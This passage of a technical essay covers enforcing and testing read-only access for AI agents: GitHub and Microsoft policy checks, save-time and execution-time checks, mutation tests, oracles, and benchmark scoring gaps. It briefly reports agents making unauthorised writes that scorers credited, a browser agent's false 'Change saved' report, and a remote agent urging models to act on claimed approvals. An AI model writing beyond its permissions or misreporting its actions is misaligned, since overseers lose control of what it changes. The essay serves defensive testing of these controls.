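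Because the writes are delayed, the agent finishes before any of its changes exist and can't check whether they worked. GitHub gives it temporary identifiers so that it can refer to an issue it has requested before that issue exists. The delay also leaves time for someone to edit an issue after the agent has read it and before the writing job runs.

#### How an author can loosen it

The agent has read-only access by default, but authors can override this. GitHub states in its FAQ that an author can give the agent direct write permissions or add custom jobs, and that the list of safe outputs doesn't restrict either. Strict mode, which is on by default, rejects write permissions at compilation. The author can disable it with one line in the same file, but a strict option on the compile command overrides that line. A company can therefore run the compiler itself with that option before it accepts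 a workflow. It can also require a named reviewer to approve each run before the writing job starts.

Agents can propose code changes, including changes to workflow files. The writing job blocks changes to workflow files by default, as GitHub's *Glossary* explains under "Protected Files". An author can allow them, or have GitHub open an issue for a person to inspect. Changing workflow files also needs an extra permission that the author must explicitly request in the settings.

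At compilation, GitHub also compares the new settings with the last accepted ones. GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* (2026) requires a warning if a workflow uses a new secret, adds or removes an action from an outside repository, or switches to a riskier kind of trigger. The compiler writes the lock file despite the warning. Lock files from before this feature have no record to compare with, so the compiler skips the comparison and records whatever the workflow contains. A questionable secret in an old workflow then becomes part of the accepted baseline without review. A company that introduces its own rule this way should review the old configurations before recording them.

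Compared with the pseudocode, GitHub's system has a thorough save-time check and strong limits at execution time, but it doesn't re-evaluate the company's policy at each run. If the company tightens its compilation rules on Wednesday, it has to recompile every workflow before Thursday morning.

### Microsoft's data policies

Microsoft's Power Platform lets employees build apps, automated flows and, through Copilot Studio, agents. These reach other services through connectors, which wrap a service's programming interface in ready-made actions. An administrator can write a data policy that blocks a whole connector or particular actions. Microsoft designed these policies mainly to keep company data from leaking, but they can also be used to make access read-only. For the support desk, an administrator would block the ticket connector's actions for updating tickets and allow those for searching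 and reading them.

Microsoft checks the policies both when someone edits a flow or agent and when it runs. Microsoft's *Data policies* states that a maker (the employee who builds a flow) can't save a flow that uses a blocked connector. Microsoft's *Impact of data policies on apps and flows* states instead that the platform saves the flow but suspends it until the maker fixes the violation. Either way, the new version doesn't run. Saving and suspending seems the better design, because a refused save can leave the previous version running, as it did for the support-desk editor who gave up and closed the page.

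In Copilot Studio, a violation disables the Publish button. The maker can download a file with a row describing each violation, and an administrator can add a contact address to the error message. These details make the save-time check more useful, because a maker who knows which tool broke which rule can often fix the violation without help.

#### After a policy change

When an administrator changes a policy, the platform reaches existing flows and agents in stages:

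1. It saves the new policy and copies it to each environment, a separate workspace within the company.
2. Flows, apps and agents check periodically for a new policy.
3. When one of them finds a change, the platform evaluates it and suspends it if it violates the policy.
4. If the policy blocks a whole connector, the platform also disables the stored connections that use it.
5. Anything that is already running fails when it tries to use a blocked action or a disabled connection.

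Microsoft says that full enforcement usually takes less than an hour but can take 24 hours in the most extreme cases, in companies with very many flows and agents. By these figures, the support desk's policy change on Wednesday at 14:00 would usually be fully enforced before 15:00, but in an extreme case it could take until 14:00 on Thursday.

| Schedule | With a check only at the next save, on Monday | Enforcement within one hour | Enforcement within 24 hours |
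|---|---|---|---|
| Daily at 06:00 | 5 runs | None | At most 1 run |
| Half past every hour | 115 runs | At most 1 run | At most 24 runs |

Periodic checking removes most of the exposure without anyone having to edit the agent, but it doesn't give the administrator a time when she can tell her staff that no agent will write. The delays may also differ between products. Microsoft says Copilot Studio enforces policy in real time, while its general account of policy changes lists chatbots among the resources that check periodically. An administrator who urgently needs to stop writes should also withdraw the account's write permission in the ticket system.

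Suspension blocks the whole run. If the morning report were a flow containing an unused action that updates data, the new policy would stop the flow and the manager would get no report on Thursday. This is reasonable for a flow with fixed steps, because removing one step could break the rest, but it is stricter than necessary for an agent that chooses its own tools.

Since early 2025, Microsoft has also enforced data policies in Copilot Studio for all customers, including on older agents that were previously exempt. An earlier finding by the security company Zenity concerned flows that already existed when an administrator introduced a policy.

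Ordinary data policies can't block certain connectors, many of which now offer tools to agents through MCP. Administrators can restrict those connectors and their tool servers through a newer feature, advanced connector policies. That feature covers only connectors to real services, not the on-off switches for Copilot Studio features such as event triggers. Microsoft is moving those switches into separate governance rules. An administrator who wants a read-only workspace therefore has to check more than one settings page.

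### Whether the execution-time check is redundant

The execution-time check applies the same function to the same agent as the save-time check, but its result can differ because the function's inputs may have changed. Even if nobody can alter the stored configuration, the second check is redundant only if every fact behind the answer stays fixed. GitHub fixes more of these facts than most systems do, yet a provider can still change a hosted tool there overnight.

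There is a better objection, which is that two checks with the same inputs also make the same mistakes. Suppose that each check misses 2% of violations, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that both miss one is:

P(both miss) = P(the save-time check misses) × P(the execution-time check misses, given that the save-time check missed)

If each check misses 2% of cases and they fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. If both rely on the same wrong label, the execution-time check misses everything the save-time check missed, so together they miss 2%, the same as either alone.

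| Why the checks miss violations | Missed by both, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated reasons | 4 |
| Half of each check's misses come from the same wrong labels, the rest from unrelated reasons | About 101 |
| All misses come from the same wrong labels | 200 |

The middle row shows how quickly the benefit disappears. Both checks miss the 100 violations caused by wrong labels they share, and unrelated misses add only about one more. Correcting the labels would nearly eliminate the total, while improving the code of either check would barely change it. Zhou and Zhang give no numbers but also argue that a check that applies its rule correctly still fails if it has the wrong description of what a tool does.

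The pseudocode falls in the bottom row for labels, because both checks use the same list. The read-only account gives the design an independent check. If the account is misconfigured in 2% of cases, for reasons unrelated to labels, it stops all but about four of the 200.

The two checks can also use different evidence. A save-time check can take minutes, which is long enough to run a tool against a mock ticket system and watch what it changes, as ToolGuardian does. A check before each call has to finish in milliseconds, so it will usually rely on a stored label. If the trial run contradicts the label, the company can correct the label before the agent's first run.

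These figures apply only to violations that already exist when the author saves. The save-time check misses all violations that arise later, for example because the policy has become stricter. On the same assumption, the execution-time check would still miss only 2% of them. A company that can build only one check should therefore build the one at execution time, and put a read-only account behind it.

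With a save-time check, fewer runs fail at 06:00, so someone is less likely to turn off the execution-time check to get the morning report back. The save-time check does not strengthen protection against changes made after saving.

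## How the two checks are tested

A working save-time check can hide a broken execution-time check. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a read-only agent can change a ticket. She turns on the read-only flag, selects `update_ticket` and presses save. The editor rejects the configuration, so no agent runs and no ticket changes. The test passes, but it would also pass if a developer had deleted the execution-time check in `call`.

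To reach that check, the test has to change the stored configuration after a successful save:

1. Save an agent with the flag off and `update_ticket` on its list.
2. Turn the flag on directly in the database, as a restored backup might. The editor would refuse this edit because of `update_ticket`.
3. Start a run and have the agent call `update_ticket`.
4. Look in the ticket system's log for a change.

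The test should run in an environment with its own database and tickets, because a failed test changes a ticket. A real model might never make the call in step 3, so a short script should replace the model and request that call every time. The agent's account needs write permission. Without it, the ticket system would reject the call, and the test would pass even if the check were missing.

The documentation of a C# library, lvlup-sw's *Read-only Dispatch*, describes a similar pair of checks. At compile time, an analyser rejects any action that declares itself read-only and also declares a change. At execution time, a dispatch method for read-only calls refuses any action whose description is missing or doesn't mark it read-only. The design is partly meant to let a test prove that a misconfigured action never reaches the code that writes. The test should also confirm that a read-only agent's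 calls go through this method, because the library's ordinary dispatch method accepts actions that write.

### Twelve cases

The expected results for the two-check design depend on the flag at save time, the flag at execution time and the company's label for the tool. Each flag has two settings and there are three labels, which makes 12 cases. When the editor should reject the save, the test confirms that it does, then writes the record directly to the database so that it can also test the call.

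| Case | Flag at saving | Flag at execution | Tool label | Expected at save | Expected at call | Result with a save-time check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read-only | Read-only | Reads | Accept | Allow | Correct |
| 2 | Read-only | Read-only | Writes | Reject | Refuse | Correct; the agent never runs |
| 3 | Read-only | Read-only | Unlabelled | Reject | Refuse | Correct; the agent never runs |
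| 4 | Read-only | Writable | Reads | Accept | Allow | Correct |
| 5 | Read-only | Writable | Writes | Reject | Allow | Safe; the author has to save again |
| 6 | Read-only | Writable | Unlabelled | Reject | Allow | Safe; the author has to save again |
| 7 | Writable | Read-only | Reads | Accept | Allow | Correct |
| 8 | Writable | Read-only | Writes | Accept | Refuse | **Wrong: the ticket changes** |
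| 9 | Writable | Read-only | Unlabelled | Accept | Refuse | **Wrong: the ticket may change** |
| 10 | Writable | Writable | Reads | Accept | Allow | Correct |
| 11 | Writable | Writable | Writes | Accept | Allow | Correct |
| 12 | Writable | Writable | Unlabelled | Accept | Allow | Correct |

A design that checks only at save time allows a forbidden call in cases 8 and 9. A test suite that never changes the flag after saving would miss this fault, because it contains only cases 1 to 3 and 10 to 12, and the design passes all six.

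The share of cases passed means little, because an execution-time check that allowed every call would pass eight of the 12, and one that refused every call would pass four.

The same test cases work with the workspace's policy in place of the agent's flag, and an administrator can change the policy without editing the database. As with GitLab's rules, a company should run the tests in each kind of session it uses.

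### Forcing a change between the check and the write

In the 12 cases, the flag changes before the run starts. It is harder to test a change that happens between a check and the write it permits, because that gap may last only milliseconds and a randomly timed change would almost always miss it. A test can instead pause the program just after the check allows the call, change the policy, and let the program continue.

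The expected result depends on where the policy is checked. If only the host checks it, before each call, the write will go through. The test then confirms a known gap, and the company can decide whether to accept it. If the ticket system checks the policy as part of the write, it should refuse the write.

When the pause falls inside the ticket system's own transaction, the administrator's change should have to wait. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports a test of this kind in which someone tried to withdraw an approval between the check and the write. The withdrawal waited for the write to finish when there was a lock, but without one the write took effect after the withdrawal. If a test with a lock waits for the withdrawal to finish before releasing the write, neither will ever finish.

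Expiry times are easier to test with a clock that the test controls. In Santos-Grueiro's test of his single-use reservations, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12, and the owner withdrew the approval at tick 11. The ticket system still accepted the reservation at tick 12, as expected from the design. It refused it at tick 13 and refused a second use. Such a test is quick and repeatable, but it can't reveal errors in real clocks.

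### Switching off each check in turn

To find out whether the tests would detect a broken check, a tester can introduce one fault on purpose, run all the tests and see whether any fail. This is called mutation testing. The table shows five such faults applied to the two-check design.

| Deliberate fault | Cases that fail |
|---|---|
| Remove the check in `save` | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Remove the check in `call` | 2, 3, 8, 9 |
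| Treat unlabelled tools as readers | 3, 6, 9 |
| Read the flag once, at the start of the run | None |
| Allow the call if the flag is missing | None |

None of the 12 cases would catch the last two faults. Catching them requires two more tests, one that changes the flag between two calls in the same run and one that deletes the flag.

*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) applies the method to software that runs agents' tool calls. All 43 tests passed on the intact software. The researchers then disabled five protections one at a time, which made 2, 15, 4, 3 and 2 tests fail. They caution that five faults are too few to show that the tests are adequate.

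When two protections overlap, a test can also pass even though one of them is missing. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tested software that rebuilds a chat from messages that may arrive twice or out of order. Their 11 checks passed a correct version and failed a version with many faults, which is the usual evidence that a test suite works. But when they removed only the filter for duplicate messages, no check failed, because the guard that keeps messages in order discarded the duplicates first. At the support desk, a read-only account could mask a missing check in `call` in the same way. The tester should therefore test the check in `call` with an account that can write, and test the read-only account by sending an update straight to the ticket system.

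Xu and Tao closed that gap with a twelfth check, froze the suite, and ran it against ten faults that an outside reader had specified without seeing the test inputs. The suite caught five. Of the other five, three had no effect with any of the test inputs, and two damaged internal data that no check examined. At the support desk, the host's single read of the flag is a fault of the first kind, because no test case changes the flag during a run. A cleared unread mark would be a fault of the second kind if the test checked only the ticket's status. Xu and Tao then added five inputs, and the suite caught the remaining five faults. They count this as a repair, not a new measurement, because they already knew which faults the suite had missed.

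Mutation testing needs more runs when a real model chooses the calls, because the same test can pass once and fail the next time. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) runs each test three times and takes the majority result. The faults it introduces include a relaxed tool restriction that silently allows a sensitive operation. The study needed 29,601 agent runs for ten workflows and 1,084 faulty versions. A scripted model avoids most of this work when the test concerns only the checks.

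### Controls that should succeed

A test that expects nothing to happen also passes if the tool is broken. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the body of a function that processes email was replaced with a line that does nothing, and GPT-5.4 had to write tests that would expose the fault. It chose messages the program had already seen, for which doing nothing was correct, so its tests passed. The reference tests used unread messages, which the working function marks as read, so they failed on the empty function. *SWE Atlas* also found that coding agents rarely test what should stay unchanged. A company that has an agent write its read-only tests should check for both weaknesses.

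Each refusal needs a matching call that succeeds. Case 8 tries to update a ticket with the flag on at execution, and case 11 makes the same call with the flag off. If the ticket doesn't change in case 11, the refusal in case 8 doesn't show that the check works, because the ticket system may have been down.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle. In one part, each scenario has four versions with the same request and policy, and only the evidence of permission changes. A checker that always approves or always refuses gets half of the versions wrong.

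Controls also show when a rule has become too strict. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing agents' permissions, reports a test with 67 deliberately altered policies. Five allowed too much, 22 blocked work they should have allowed, and two did both. Testing only for excess permission would have missed the 22. Of the remaining policies, 31 did not change the results and seven were invalid.

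In the last kind of control, the tester makes a change that shouldn't affect the agent's access. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that numbers each period in which an agent's authority stays the same. After a change reduced the agent's authority and began period 2, the system refused a permission from period 1. In the control, an unrelated change didn't start a new period. For the support desk, the tester could correct a spelling mistake in the instructions and confirm that the morning report still runs.

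### Random sequences of edits and runs

People who write test cases tend to include the changes they have already thought of. A program can instead generate long random sequences of saves, imports, restored backups, new labels, policy changes and runs. After each sequence, it tests one rule for every write in the ticket system's log:

If the agent wrote at time t, then flag(t) = writable and policy(t) = writable.

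The test should finish each step before starting the next, so that a write in progress during a policy change doesn't count as a failure. When a sequence breaks the rule, common testing tools remove steps until they find a short sequence that still fails, such as a save with the flag off, a policy change and a run.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) uses random tests to compare a system that governs agents with a second implementation of its rules, which is 148 lines long and exists only for testing. The tests check seven properties on 10,000 inputs each, including that a refused instruction halts the rest of its sequence. Because the second implementation directly translates the formal specification, the tests can find where the running system departs from the specification, but not mistakes in the specification itself.

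Where there are few possibilities, a test can try them all. The *Agenra* tests included all 24 orders of a policy with four permissions.

### Where the verdict comes from

The agent's own report is poor evidence that no write happened. In one of Santos-Grueiro's browser tests, the page displayed "Change saved" after the unprotected agent had changed the wrong account. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, all 60 test runs with a forced crash returned success, despite duplicated actions. The host's log is better evidence, but it lists only calls that passed through the host. The ticket system's log also covers writes that arrived by another route.

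*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing repairs in web applications. Comparing the application's responses can reveal an unauthorised read but can't show whether an unauthorised write happened, so the researchers inspect the database. Each test leaves no changes behind, so the order of the tests doesn't affect the results. For a read-only agent, the tester should read the log as well as the final data, since an agent could close a ticket and reopen it before the test ends.

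The program that decides whether a test passed, known as an oracle, should not reuse the code it is checking. If the test called `permitted_tools` to work out the expected results, a mistake in that function would appear in both the expected and actual results, and the test would still pass. Writing out the 12 expected results by hand avoids this.

Santos-Grueiro fixed the expected outcomes of his commit-time authorisation tests before running them. For several sets of cases, he also published a hash of those outcomes so readers could detect later edits. In the tests with live agents, his oracle used only the records of the approval owners and the receiving service, not the model's text. The tests withdrew some approvals after a check had passed.

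He also tested whether the oracle merely repeated the check's result. On three systems, he gave the first check false information that the approval was still current. The check passed each time, but the oracle classified every resulting write as unauthorised.

Predictions fixed in advance are more informative when they include failures. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) predicted the outcomes of 28 cases in which software might do something other than what a person had approved, and all 28 predictions were correct. Five of the controls it tested prevented 60 actions outside the approval, while three comparison versions let through the actions that the researchers had predicted they would.

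### Full credit for unauthorised changes

A benchmark with a reliable oracle can still miss a violation if the oracle doesn't check permission. τ-bench is a set of tasks in which an agent serves simulated customers, and its official scorer compares the final database with the correct one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its retail tasks (changing an address, returning an order and cancelling one) and required the agent to have a current approval. Five models each did the tasks under several conditions.

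| Condition | Successes according to the official scorer, of 15 | Unauthorised changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval stands, no check | 11 | 0 |
| Approval stands, with a check | 13 | 0 |
| Owner withdraws approval just before the first change, no check | 13 | 13 |
| Owner withdraws approval just before the first change, with a check | 0 | 0 |

The scorer gave full credit for all 13 unauthorised changes because the database ended up as the task required. It gave no credit to the runs where the check correctly stopped the change. A company that chose a system by this score alone would pick the one without the check.

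Santos-Grueiro added the approval rule, so this isn't a mistake in τ-bench's original scoring. But a company that adapts an existing benchmark for its own agents should separately record whether each change was authorised and whether the task succeeded.

### No violations because no attempts

A count of violations is meaningful only if the agent tried to write. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) describes a test system in which an agent reads local data through MCP and can then contact a remote agent through a second protocol. A check blocks any tool call that would change data without approval, and no such call got through in 640 trials with four models.

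No model requested a tool that changes data, so the check never had to block one. This was true even though, in half of the planned trials, the remote agent either claimed that someone had already approved an action and urged the model to carry it out, or said that approval was pending. Mahapatra therefore treats the absence of requests as a property of the test system, not as evidence of how safe the models are, and calls for a positive control, a condition known to produce such requests.

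Zero failures in 640 real attempts would be much stronger evidence. If each attempt has an independent chance p of getting past the check, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Forbidden writes attempted, with no failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
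| 59 | 5% |
| 640 | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 640 attempts, the bound is about 0.5%. With none, the data can't rule out a check that fails every time.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the agent will make in use. Sending the same scripted call to the same code 640 times is closer to one attempt, because the code will normally do the same thing each time. Varying the tool, the route and the timing of the change is more useful. A test report should state how many forbidden writes reached the check and how many got through.

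### CleverAgents' 18 scenarios

Even a project with a test suite dedicated to read-only access can miss important cases. CleverAgents is a small open-source platform for running automated agents. A plan that comes from a read-only action carries a read-only flag, and several parts of the software are supposed to enforce it.

In February 2026, Hamza Khyari closed a loophole in one of these checks with *feat(security): enforce read-only actions* (Khyari, 2026). Each tool has separate read-only and writing marks. The old check blocked a writing tool only if it lacked the read-only mark, so a tool with both marks could run on a read-only plan. The new check blocks every tool marked as writing. Khyari added 18 test scenarios, and all of them passed.

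The reviewer, Brent Edwards, found that the checks might still do nothing. He could find no production code that passed the plan's read-only flag to two of them; only the tests did. Some scenarios also raised the expected error themselves without calling the real software. CleverAgents' *Read-only action enforcement*, the first version of the scenario file, includes a scenario in which a read-only action should reject an unsuitable skill, but Edwards could find no such validation in the product. He wrote that these tests "will pass even if enforcement is missing."

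Khyari connected the flag to one of the two checks and replaced the simulated scenarios. He removed the claim about skills from the documentation because the product didn't have that feature yet. Edwards had also commented that the change deleted unrelated commands, but Khyari rejected this, saying it only added lines. In his reply, he didn't mention any new production code that passes the flag to the other check, the one with the loophole. Edwards approved the revised version, and the project merged it on 26 February.

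The 18 scenarios in the CleverAgents change still have gaps:

- None uses a tool with both marks. If someone restored the old exception, all 18 would still pass.
- Four of the seven scenarios for the corrected check use the same combination, a writing tool without the read-only mark on a read-only plan. Only the names of the tools and plans differ.
- One expects a tool with neither mark to run on a read-only plan. In the 12-case table, the host refuses an unlabelled tool.
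- None changes the flag after the plan exists.

According to CleverAgents' *Security*, the platform's command-line program blocks the execution of a read-only plan without calling the rest of the software. A test that starts such a plan from the command line would therefore pass without reaching the deeper checks, which is the same problem described at the start of this section.

### Wrong labels, unlisted routes and live settings

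All 12 cases assume the company's label is correct. If the company has labeled `read_ticket` as a reader but the tool clears the unread mark, the host allows the call, as the test expects, and every case passes. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges a similar limit, since his oracle and the receiving service could share an error in the policy.

A trial run like ToolGuardian's can catch some wrong labels. For each tool marked as a reader, the tester creates a new, unread ticket, copies every field, calls the tool and compares the ticket's fields with the copies. The company should repeat this test regularly, in case the provider changes the tool.

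Tests also can't cover a route to the ticket system that nobody has listed. If the agent has a shell and the tests use only the ticket tools, a perfect result provides no evidence about the shell. The company can look for such routes during ordinary runs by comparing the ticket system's log of writes under the agent's account with the host's log of allowed calls. Every write should match an allowed call. A write without a match came by another route or from another program using the same account, which is a good reason to give each agent its own account. The comparison can't reveal a route that no agent has used.

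The live system may differ from the test environment, for example if a fix such as GitLab's is switched on only for the tests. To check the live system, a company can keep a harmless ticket there and have a scripted read-only agent try to change it every morning. If the ticket changes, the company should stop its other read-only agents until it knows why.
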